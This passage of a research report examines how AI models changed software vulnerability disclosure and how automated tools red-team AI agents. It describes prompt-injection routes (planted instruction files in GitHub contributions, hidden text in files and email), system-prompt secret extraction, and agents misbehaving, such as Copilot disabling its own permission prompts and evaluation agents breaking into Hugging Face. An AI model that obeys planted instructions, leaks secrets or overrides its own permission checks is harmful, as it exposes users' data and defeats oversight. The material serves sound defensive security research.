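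The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), names twelve partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations got access to the model, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. One of the model's early finds was a flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw.

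### Comparing firms with and without access

Mosk compares the before-and-after change in flaw counts at 13 firms with access, the twelve partners and IBM, with the change at 267 Chinese firms. Looking only at firms with access would be misleading, because public AI models were improving over the same months and could have raised every firm's count. Anthropic has barred Chinese-owned companies from its models since September 2025, so none of the 267 could join. The Chinese group includes Huawei and Lenovo, but two makers of home routers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for more than two fifths of its flaws.

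Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Invented firm | Flaws a month before | Flaws a month after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| With access | 20 | 50 | 2.5 times |
| Without access | 4 | 5 | 1.25 times |

Disclosures at the firm with access would probably have grown by a factor of 1.25 anyway, as they did at the firm without it. Dividing 2.5 by 1.25 gives 2, so access doubled the firm's disclosures. Using only the first row would put the increase from access at 150% instead of 100%.

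Mosk does the same calculation with logarithms, which turn ratios into differences: (ln 50 − ln 20) − (ln 5 − ln 4) = 0.916 − 0.223 = 0.693, and e^0.693 = 2. For the real firms, the result is 0.784 over the six months before and after the launch. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, firms with access published about 120% more flaws than they would have if their counts had grown like the Chinese firms', or roughly 36 extra flaws per firm each month.

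The calculation assumes that the two groups would have grown at the same rate without Mythos. Nobody can observe that directly, so Mosk repeated the calculation in ways that should show if the assumption is false.

| Version of the calculation | Estimated increase |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 120% |
| Pretending that access began a year earlier | None (−3%) |
| Allowing the 13 firms a growth trend of their own | 99% |
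| Leaving out one of the 13 firms at a time | 100% to 139% |
| Using only 27 well-known Chinese technology firms | About 90% |
| Separating out Claude Opus 4.6, a public model from February 2026 | 63% |
| Using 26 large firms outside China, up to May 2026 | 40% |

He also checked whether China had begun to hold back flaws, which would have made the 13 firms look better by comparison. Chinese law already requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days. But Chinese vendors published more of their own flaws after the launch, and independent issuers, who don't need a vendor's permission, also published more flaws.

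The last two rows of the table matter most. Chinese firms could not use any recent Claude model, so some of the 120% may come from Opus 4.6 rather than Mythos. But the 63% is probably too low, because the partners were already using Mythos in March and that calculation attributes March's increase to Opus 4.6.

The comparison with large firms outside China has to stop in May, when about 150 more organisations joined the programme (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), so it misses the months when disclosures rose most. These firms could also use good American models throughout, unlike the Chinese firms, which may be another reason the gap is smaller. The evidence that access increased disclosures is good, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

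### Who found the extra flaws

The vendors' own teams increased their output most, but outsiders still found more flaws in these firms' products than the firms did.

| Finder | Flaws per firm each month before access | After access |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own team | 3.9 | 31.9 |
| Outsiders | 17.9 | 54.0 |
| Unknown | 7.3 | 29.7 |

These averages are not adjusted for growth elsewhere, and a few very large firms dominate them. Among flaws with a known finder, the vendors' share rose from 18% to 37%. Some of that rise could come from firms crediting their own teams more often, since finding a flaw with Mythos was good publicity.

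Outside reports tripled, which is surprising if outsiders had weaker tools. Reports from people who had not been credited with finding a flaw in 2024 quadrupled, and many of these newcomers were probably using public AI models. Some outsiders also had Mythos, including Anthropic, which used it to search other organisations' software. The flaws it found there count as outside discoveries.

The firms do not seem to have been clearing out old reports, because the median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22. The extra flaws were not mostly trivial either, since the number that could do a lot of damage rose about two and a half times. Attackers made little visible use of the extra flaws in the first months. The number of flaws under attack did not change noticeably, although Mosk's data cannot rule out an increase smaller than a doubling.

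### More flaws than vendors could fix

Mosk found no sign that fixes slowed. He used reports from Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which records when it tells a vendor about a flaw and publishes an advisory after the vendor ships a fix. Relative to other vendors, firms with access were no slower than before, and Mosk could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which pass many of these fixes on to users, still took a median of one day.

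But these figures leave out flaws that nobody has fixed yet. In an update that May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. Most of the flaws Mythos found were therefore still unpublished, and many were probably unfixed.

In Anthropic's work on open-source software, the delay arises after flaws are found. By 22 May Mythos had flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. People had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

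A vendor could thus have a long private list of flaws in its product while its public record barely changed. Buyers could therefore rely less on the public record to judge how many flaws a vendor knew about.

### A better model or more searching

The firms that received Mythos also received free usage and a reason to look hard at their own code. Mosk's method cannot separate the effects of these three things, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) suggests that the difference matters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an attack that exploits it. It combined about 15 tests, most of them of writing attacks, and placed Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

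Epoch AI had no comparable test for finding flaws, and the evidence was mixed. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. But in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos was better than the AI tools the project had already used.

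The start-up AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it, particularly if the tester has already chosen which code to show the model. Epoch AI concludes that the main improvement in finding flaws may be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Both would still save a security team a great deal of work.

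If much of the increase came from extra searching, outsiders' main disadvantage was having less money rather than lacking the model. A vendor can search millions of lines of its own code and pay for it from its security budget, while a bounty researcher has to pay for the search upfront and hope to find a flaw that nobody else has reported.

Disclosures kept rising through the summer. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 notable organisations in June and about 2,500 in July. The monthly record before the Mythos announcement was roughly 490. These totals include flaws that outsiders found, and Epoch AI notes that greater interest in looking for flaws may explain some of the rise.

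### Where the outside researchers went

To see how the launch affected existing outsiders, Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who were credited with at least one flaw from 2024 and did not work for a Glasswing firm. He calculated what share of each one's 2024 flaws was in the 13 firms' code, then compared how output changed after the launch for those with high and low shares. The table gives his estimates for someone whose 2024 flaws were all in the 13 firms' code, with ranges calculated from his standard errors.

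| Output after the launch | Change relative to researchers who had not worked on that code | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the 13 firms' code | 57% fewer | 7% to 80% fewer |
| Flaws in other vendors' code outside China | 2.4 times as many | 1.1 to 5.3 times |
| All flaws | 63% more | 5% fewer to 2.8 times as many |

Mosk concludes that outside researchers moved to code where they were not competing with vendors. If he is right, researchers who had been searching Microsoft's or Google's code began to find flaws in the code of companies that never had access to Mythos, so Mythos indirectly helped those companies.

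The 57% fall is relative to the comparison researchers, so specialists' own reports may have fallen by much less. After the launch, the number of flaws found in the 13 firms' products by finders already active in 2024 roughly doubled. If the comparison researchers' reports doubled too, a specialist whose own reports fell by only 13% would produce the same 57% estimate.

The absolute numbers are also small. Before the launch, researchers who worked mostly on the 13 firms' code found an average of about one flaw a year there. The estimated loss is therefore about one flaw every two years, and the estimated gain in other vendors' code is about one every three years. These are averages, and a few researchers find far more flaws than the rest.

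The finding that researchers did not leave the market is weaker than it sounds. In a typical month before the launch, only about 7% of the specialists had a flaw published, so someone who quit in May would be hard to tell from someone who kept working but had nothing published that summer. Mosk's estimate is consistent with a fall from 7% to about 5%.

Part of the movement may have had other causes. Mosk points out that the specialists' reports on the 13 firms' code were already gradually declining during 2025. Microsoft also extended its bounties to open-source components and other companies' code, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). That gave researchers who had studied only Microsoft's own code a reason to look elsewhere. Apple, one of the 13 firms, set a limit on reports, which The Next Web says came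 with a 30-day waiting period. This would have reduced the number of flaws outsiders could report to Apple, but only towards the end of the study.

Bounty prices changed in a way that fits Mosk's explanation. Single flaws had become easy to find. After a surge in AI-assisted reports, Google cut some rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser to a tenth of their former level, according to SecurityWeek. It still offered up to $250,000 for a complete exploit chain, which combines several flaws into a full attack, and expected its total payments in 2026 to exceed the previous year's record of $17.1 million.

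### Flaws that a machine can confirm

AI tools should be best at finding flaws that a computer can confirm. For example, if a program reserves space for 100 characters and an attacker sends 120, the extra characters overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and the program may crash. An AI tool can test for such a flaw by sending the 120 characters and checking for a crash, then try thousands of variations without a person having to confirm each result.

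Other flaws do not cause a crash. Lilli would show one employee's search history to another while running exactly as its programmers had written it. The finder has to know that the history was meant to be private to recognise this as a flaw.

Mosk sorted the flaws to see whether the increase came only from machine-verifiable ones. That category includes memory errors and older kinds of injection, such as SQL injection. His complex category covers flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks and weak cryptography.

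| Type of flaw | Estimated increase at firms with access |
|---|---|
| Memory errors | 90% |
| Everything except memory errors | 116% |
| Machine-verifiable | 128% |
| Complex | 105% |

The differences between the rows are well within the margin of error. The gains therefore extended beyond flaws that a crash confirms, which is good evidence that AI helps with other kinds too. Mythos may not have found the complex flaws on its own, because the figures include outsiders' reports, and a vendor's engineers can tell the model what a product is supposed to allow or make that judgment afterwards.

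Outside researchers changed whose code they searched, but they apparently did not shift towards flaws that need more judgement. Among those who had worked on the 13 firms' code, finds of memory errors rose by an estimated 59% and finds of other flaws by an estimated 34%, but these estimates are too imprecise to show a difference between the two.

### What the results imply for AI products

Mosk's data covers all software, and very little of it concerns AI assistants. Most of the increase came from firms whose records consist largely of conventional flaws. Google's disclosures rose from 70 a month before the launch to 671 a month between June and September, and Microsoft's rose from about 100 to 592. Anthropic, which built Mythos and sells mainly AI products, went from one a month to between two and three. Flaws that Anthropic fixed on its own servers may never have received a CVE.

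The increase in complex flaws is some reason to expect that a model like Mythos could also find weaknesses in assistants, but the category is too broad to show whether it can. A missing permission check is often visible in one part of a program's code, while EchoLeak depended on features of two different products, Copilot's email search and an image service in Teams, that each worked as intended. Mosk's categories do not list prompt injection separately, and a vendor that records it as command injection would place it among the machine-verifiable flaws.

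Reading code also gives a vendor less of an advantage with an assistant than with an operating system, because part of an assistant's behaviour comes from its model and nobody can see that part in the code. Both the vendor and outsiders have to test the product to see how it behaves, although the vendor can test more cheaply and see what happens on its servers.

Rehberger's attack on Claude Code's auto mode came months after Anthropic began using Mythos. Anthropic thought the product was working as designed. The disagreement was over what Claude Code should be allowed to do without asking, so a better search tool would not have changed Anthropic's view. Outsiders may therefore keep a larger role in AI products than in browsers or operating systems, but Mosk's study cannot confirm this.

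### Who could use such models after June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the general public, but its safeguards made it less useful to outside researchers. When the safeguards detected a request about cybersecurity, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. In Anthropic's tests the safeguards stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks. Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, the same model without those limits.

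Even this arrangement was soon interrupted. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone after a White House directive on 12 June against their use by foreign nationals. Anthropic later restored them.

From 21 August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 search their own code and suggest repairs, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). This helped companies that write software, including many smaller vendors, but not researchers testing another company's assistant.

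Independent researchers could not apply for access to Mythos models until 6 October, after Mosk's comparison ends. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access. Individuals, including bounty hunters, can apply for the lowest by proving their identity, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. This level lets them use the models to check whether a suspected flaw is real. Writing attacks and testing systems by breaking into them require a higher level, which is open only to organisations.

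A security firm can qualify for that higher level with a recent CVE credit in its own name. A small firm without one or a similar credential must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. CodeWall could not have qualified that way at the time of the McKinsey attack, because it was a one-person company. The CVE route may also be difficult for people who study AI assistants, because many of the flaws they find never get a CVE or, like two of Rehberger's, get one that does not name the finder.

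## What an automated tool would have to do

To find EchoLeak, Aim Labs needed an account to attack, something worth stealing and a way to tell whether the theft had worked. An automated tool with access to a strong model would still need all three to find a similar flaw. The finders' work can be divided into eight tasks, and by late 2026 tools could do some of them much better than others.

1. Set up a realistic account with connected data, and a separate attacker who has only an outsider's access.
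2. Find every route by which an outsider's text can reach the model.
3. Get the model to follow an instruction despite filters and its own training.
4. Find a way to send data out, or an action that does real damage.
5. Join these steps into one attack.
6. Prove the harm with a success check.
7. Judge whether the attack breaks a rule that the vendor accepts.
8. Repeat the attack, and variations on it, after the vendor's fix.

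In the table, "little" means that the answer was obvious or that a standard method was enough.

| Task | Claude Code DNS leak | EchoLeak | Email agents | Comment and Control | Lilli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and attacker | Little | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Routes in | Little | Yes | Little | Yes | Yes |
| Instruction followed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Way out or harmful action | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes | No |
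| Joining the steps | Little | Yes | Little | Yes | Yes |
| Success check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vendor's rule | Little | Little | Little | Yes | Little |
| Retest | Not reported | Yes | Not yet | Partly | Not reported |

An automated tool would have to do the fewest tasks to find Lilli's flaws, because they were conventional and the database returned the data directly to whoever queried it. For the email agents, the tool would have to do a lot of installation work but little searching, since every agent read email and could send it. To find EchoLeak and Comment and Control, it would have to do almost everything on the list.

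### What garak, PyRIT and promptfoo can test

The free tools garak, PyRIT and promptfoo can now test agents as well as models, so older descriptions of them are out of date. They differ mainly in where they put the hostile text and how they decide whether an attack worked.

The Agent Breaker test in garak, which is off by default, starts from a list of the agent's tools, or asks the agent for one. A second model looks for weaknesses in each tool and writes an attack. A model judges from the agent's replies whether the attack worked. If it failed, the second model tries an improved version, up to five times per tool by default. Garak sends every attack as a user's message, so against the accountant's assistant it could show that a hostile user can misuse the file search, but not that a stranger can do so through an email.

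PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit, can put the hostile text where an assistant will read it. In the example in Microsoft's *Cross-domain Prompt Injection (XPIA) Workflow*, the tool uploads a file with hidden instructions, and an assistant then summarises the file. Some assistants can't be started by a program, so Microsoft also provides a version in which a person starts the assistant and pastes in its reply. That would work with almost any assistant, but one person could run only a few tests an hour. Microsoft's *XPIA* describes another framework, which can plant text in a mailbox, a document store or a file system. The agent fails the test if it follows the planted instructions, for example by sending data out or running a command.

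Promptfoo goes furthest for coding agents. Its *Coding Agent Plugins* lists 13 tests, which cover much of what Rehberger and Guan tried by hand, including hidden instructions in project files, stolen credentials and changes to automated tasks that would leak data later. One test checks for unapproved network traffic, including DNS lookups, so it might have caught the leak in Claude Code. Other tests check whether the agent has changed protected files. They could have caught Copilot turning off its own permission requests, but only if the tester had thought to mark the settings file as protected.

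A person therefore has to plan part of the test first. Promptfoo's *How to Red Team Coding Agents* tells testers to write down which folders the agent may change, which credentials it may read and which sites it may contact. They should also create any files that a test mentions, because otherwise the result may show only that the agent was willing to do something harmful. Promptfoo's test for other applications is simpler and, according to its *Indirect Prompt Injection Plugin*, places untrusted text in the prompt and inspects the output.

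Vaughan (2026) notes in *Red-Teaming Codex CLI Agents with Promptfoo* that OpenAI acquired promptfoo in March 2026. OpenAI therefore owns a tool that buyers might use to compare its coding agent with its competitors' agents. Independent alternatives exist, such as MiDojo, a free framework that Red Hat (2026) built to attack agents in the environment where they run.

In all of these tests, the tester or the tool's designer chooses in advance where the hostile text goes. Finding a route nobody has listed, like the log entries Tenable used to reach Gemini, still seems to be mostly human work.

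### Testing coding agents on GitHub itself

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) automatically sets up accounts and attackers for one kind of product, coding agents that review contributions on GitHub. For each test, the free tool creates a new project, installs the agent and submits a hostile contribution. It then checks GitHub's records to see what the agent did and deletes the project.

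The team tried eleven attacks on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack applied to every agent, and 15 of the 23 combinations of attack and agent succeeded. At least one serious attack succeeded against each company's agent in the configurations tested. The team ran each attack five times, and on GitHub all five runs of an attack always gave the same result.

The most serious attacks used the file in which a project's owner gives an agent standing instructions. A stranger can include such a file in a proposed change, and the agent that reviews the change may load the file first and treat it as the owner's. In one test, Claude reviewed a change that contained a weak security check and a file with a note that another team handled such code. Claude did not mention the weak check, although it flagged the same check when the file was absent.

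An attack's route often mattered more than its wording. Six of nine models resisted every attempt to steal data or sway a review through the text of a contribution or bug report, but seven followed hostile instructions in the owner's file. The team then had a model reword two of the attacks ten times each and tested the new versions on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They all failed in the contribution's text but worked in the file. A tool that only tried new wordings in the text would have reported the agent as safe.

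Most earlier tests of this kind ran in simulators, which imitate an agent's tools instead of running them. Isbarov and colleagues compared results from three simulators with the real results for 69 combinations of attack, model and task, 14 of which had succeeded on GitHub.

| Simulator | Real successes it missed | Failures it predicted would succeed | Agreement with GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 of 14 | 8 of 55 | 74% |
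| InjecAgent | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 80% |
| ToolEmu | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 80% |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu have the higher agreement only because they predicted that every attack would fail, and most did. The simulators lacked details such as a file in which GitHub's software had stored a credential. When a model followed the attacker's instructions and looked for that file, it found nothing, and the simulator recorded a failed attack. These miss rates may not apply to other products, because the comparison deliberately included many attacks that depend on such details and the three simulators were not designed for GitHub agents.

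One attack that Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed shows why the attacker needs a separate account. A failing test would produce an error message with hidden instructions, and the agent repairing the failure would follow them and replace a published version of the software with unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five attempts from the project owner's account. When it came from an outsider's account, GitHub never started the agent, so a tester with only the owner's account would have reported a serious flaw that no stranger could exploit.

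GitInject tests attacks that someone has already thought of and does not search for flaws by itself. People chose and designed the eleven attacks, with a model suggesting some ideas, and at least two were of a type that other researchers had already published. The tool makes it quick to learn whether an idea works on the real product.

### Getting a model to follow an instruction

Writing attacks is probably the easiest of the eight tasks to automate. The university team had a model write its hostile emails. Guy (2026), in *Building an Indirect Prompt Injection Workflow*, used OpenAI's Codex to write, test and refine hidden instructions against a purpose-built chatbot running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6.

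*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) reports a much broader study, Nevan, of 363 models available through OpenRouter, which offers models from many vendors. The researchers put the same random 16-character code in each model's system prompt, with an order never to reveal it. An agent running on the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tried to get the code, with a researcher directing it for most of the study. The agent succeeded with 296 models, or 82%, and failed with 50. The other 17 were unusable for the test.

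| Stage | Models that revealed the code |
|---|---|
| Techniques prepared in advance | 234 |
| Techniques from research papers | 2 |
| The agent working alone for about 5.5 hours | 59 |
| The agent and the researcher working on the models that remained | 1 |

Many models refused to state the code but included it when they translated or paraphrased their instructions. Checking for success only required searching each reply for the exact code. The researchers removed the code from everything the attacking agent saw, so the agent could not learn it from one model and claim to have extracted it from another.

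In the last stage, the researcher and the agent held more than 2,700 conversations and obtained one more code. Only the most resistant models remained, including two of the strongest, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, so this does not show that the researcher's help was worthless. A cheap agent with known tricks can therefore get past most models, but a vendor that uses one of the best may be much harder to attack this way.

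The study also counts a model as beaten after a single leak, even if the model had refused many times before. It used only direct conversation, and the code had no stated purpose. A model might guard a customer's password more carefully, or be easier to mislead through an email than through a user's message.

An automated attacker may also learn less from its failures when it targets a finished product. When an attack on Copilot produces nothing, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the filter blocked the email, the search did not retrieve it or the model ignored it. Each would require a different change to the email. A vendor's own tool could read the server's logs to find out which happened.

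### Finding a way out and joining the steps

A tool can easily detect data that reaches a server the tester controls. Thinking of a route there is harder, especially one through a service the vendor trusts. Promptfoo's tests can recognise a planted secret even after an agent has reversed it or encoded it in some common ways. But in Meged's attack on Claude Code, the secret left only as changes in download counts on an approved site, so the tests would have found nothing to match.

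AI agents can combine conventional security flaws, as CodeWall's did at McKinsey. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, which is evidence that agents can chain attacks on a live AI platform.

There is less evidence for chains that depend on a model's own behaviour, as EchoLeak did. One GitInject attack on Google's agent had two parts. The agent treated a planted instruction file as trusted, and a command in that file recovered a key that Google's software was meant to hide. The same command failed when it was placed in the contribution's text. The tool confirmed that the two parts worked together, but it had not combined them by itself.

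### Proving that a flaw is real

A team at the University of Illinois built SLYP, an agent that looks for flaws in parts of Windows for which Microsoft publishes no source code. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) reports 39 previously unknown flaws, for which Microsoft had assigned 23 CVEs and paid $203,000 in bounties, an average of about $5,200 per flaw.

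In most of these flaws, two requests arrive at almost the same time, and one releases a piece of memory that the other is still using. SLYP first reads a translation of the program's machine code and reports functions that look vulnerable. It then writes a small program to trigger the flaw, runs it on a test copy of Windows and looks for a crash. If nothing crashes, it revises the small program and tries again.

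The researchers compared SLYP with two general coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, on 20 Windows components with 64 known vulnerable functions. SLYP found all 64, Codex 61 and Claude Code 49. The best version of a conventional analysis tool found 35 and raised 216 false alarms, while SLYP raised two to four. The list of 64 came mainly from what the three agents had found, so the scores cannot show how many flaws all of them missed. Each agent's score also uses the best of its three runs on each component.

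The general agents did far worse at proving the flaws. The researchers gave them 40 cases in which the vulnerable function was already known and asked for a program that caused a crash.

| What the agent could use | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic tools for reading the code | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| The same, plus a way to run a program and see whether it caused a crash | 13 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
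| All of SLYP's tools | 22 of 40 | 26 of 40 |

With the same models, SLYP proved 23 and 27 cases, so the general agents were weak at validation mainly because they could not run their programs or see the result. The model also mattered, since the small model Haiku 4.5 proved only five cases with all the same tools.

For an AI assistant, the nearest equivalent of a crash is a made-up secret arriving at the tester's server. Promptfoo looks for this kind of evidence first and asks a model to grade the result only if it finds none. It also distinguishes an agent that only offers to reveal a file from one that opens it.

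Some harms leave no such evidence. When a hostile file misleads a reviewing agent into overlooking a weakness, the only sign is a missing warning. Isbarov and colleagues used a model to judge these results, then checked every verdict themselves.

### New flaws and rediscovered ones

The 39 flaws SLYP found were new, and finding new flaws is stronger evidence of skill than finding known ones. *HoF-Bench*, a test by AISLE, measures only rediscovery. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) took 95 flaws that AISLE's AI had found in open-source software and asked ten inexpensive models to find them again in the unpatched code.

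The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws in four attempts. Using several models helped because they missed different flaws. Three cheap models with four attempts each found 70 flaws for $66, while the best single model cost $128.

However, the researchers told the models which files to examine, usually about 900 lines of code in total, instead of having them search a whole project. Every test also contained a flaw. The models reported three or four possible flaws for each one they rediscovered, and a person would have had to check them all.

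Both studies concern conventional flaws in program code. Nevan and GitInject tested the behaviour of models and agents, but mostly with techniques that people had supplied. None of the four tested whether an agent could start with an unfamiliar assistant and discover a complete attack like EchoLeak.

### Vendors' rules and repeated tests

A tool can check a rule only after someone has stated it. The rule "Claude Code must ask before it contacts an unapproved site" is easy to test. People can disagree about whether auto mode should have allowed the steps in Rehberger's 2026 attack, and Anthropic thought it should. A tool could use a vendor's bounty rules and past advisories to predict which reports the vendor would accept, but even GitHub's staff changed their minds about Guan's report.

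A failed test also needs interpretation. Promptfoo asks the tester to decide whether the model chose badly, the software around it allowed too much, the records were incomplete or an earlier test left something behind. The last is a common problem with coding agents because they change the files they work on. A secret left over from one test can turn up in the next and look like a new leak, so each test needs a fresh copy of the project.

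Retesting is much easier to automate. GitInject can repeat an attack on a new project after every update, and Isbarov and colleagues used it to compare possible fixes. They tried nine attacks that arrive through proposed changes. A one-line setting that stopped GitHub's software from storing a credential cut the number that worked from nine to six, without affecting any of the agent's five normal tasks. Adding limits on the agent's tools and removing instruction files cut the number to two, but the agent could do only four of the five tasks.

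A tester needs many attempts before concluding that a fix works. An attack that fails five times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 43%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, a tester would need 59 failures in a row. A program could run that many attempts with little effort, though doing so by hand would be tedious.

Even 59 failures would cover only the original attack. After each of Anthropic's fixes to Claude Code's GitHub agent, Meged found a different command or website that did the same job. A good retest would also try permitted commands and sites similar to the one the vendor just blocked.

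### Whether people or test environments are the main limit

Microsoft's AI red team wrote in 2025 that automated tools could not replace human judgement. The opposite view is that agents already have most of the skill and lack only access to products and a place to test their ideas. SLYP is the best evidence for this view. Two general agents that had proved none of the flaws proved more than half of them after the researchers changed only the agents' tools.

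GitInject also supports this. Claude proposed a flawed attack that looked convincing, but one run from the right account was enough to reject it. An agent with that account could have done the run without a person's help. In Nevan, the agent got the code from 59 models without anyone directing it.

But people had already made important choices in each study. The SLYP team told the agent what type of flaw to look for and which parts of Windows to examine, then confirmed the findings by hand. Nevan's researchers defined success as the appearance of one exact code. At McKinsey, CodeWall's agent could recognise with little guidance that other people's search histories were private, but it is less obvious what an assistant should be allowed to do with a supplier's email.

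Access and test environments therefore seem to be the main limits when a computer can tell whether an attack has worked. Otherwise, someone still has to decide what the product must never do. This may take less human time than it seems, because a person can write a rule once, such as "no outside email may cause a file to leave the company", and a tool can then test it thousands of times. Harms that nobody thought to forbid are harder to test for.

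The two views could be tested directly by giving an agent a business account with Copilot and a separate outside mailbox, then counting how many of its reports of new flaws Microsoft accepted over several months. Having the agent search an old version of Copilot for EchoLeak would prove less, since a recent model may have been trained on Ravia's explanation.

### Limits on testing live products

An outsider can install an open-source agent and attack it on a private computer. Promptfoo's staff did this with OpenClaw, an agent that can browse the web and send messages. Promptfoo reports that a malicious page made the agent read local documents and send false reports of an incident. The messages went to simulated email and text services on the same machine, so nobody received them.

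Hosted assistants such as Copilot run only on the vendor's servers, so an outsider has to test the live product. Attacking it without permission can be a crime, and most AI vendors offer no safe harbour. Even where one exists, it may not cover a program that sends thousands of hostile messages. As the McKinsey case showed, a program may also access real people's data before anyone can stop it.

Isbarov and colleagues kept their experiments within strict limits. They attacked only projects they had created, acted as both attacker and victim, and paid for the models and computing time themselves. One of their attacks makes an agent do unnecessary work to increase the project owner's bill. They calculated that each hostile contribution could cost the owner up to $1.11, but did not send hundreds of them to measure the effect. They also left out an attack that would have required producing material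 that vendors prohibit.

Hidden instructions can also reach the wrong target if a tester puts them on a public web page, where a stranger's assistant may read and follow them. A careful tool would put them in a private test account or on a page that responds only to the tester's own agent, and would use instructions that could send out only a made-up secret.

Automated tools also make attacks easier for people who ignore such limits. Isbarov and colleagues told the vendors and waited an agreed period, then published GitInject with working versions of all eleven attacks. They argue that attackers could already find the vulnerable projects, and that owners need to know about the easy defences. But a search in September 2026 found about 30,300 GitHub setup files for Anthropic's agent alone, and many of their maintainers will probably never hear of the study.
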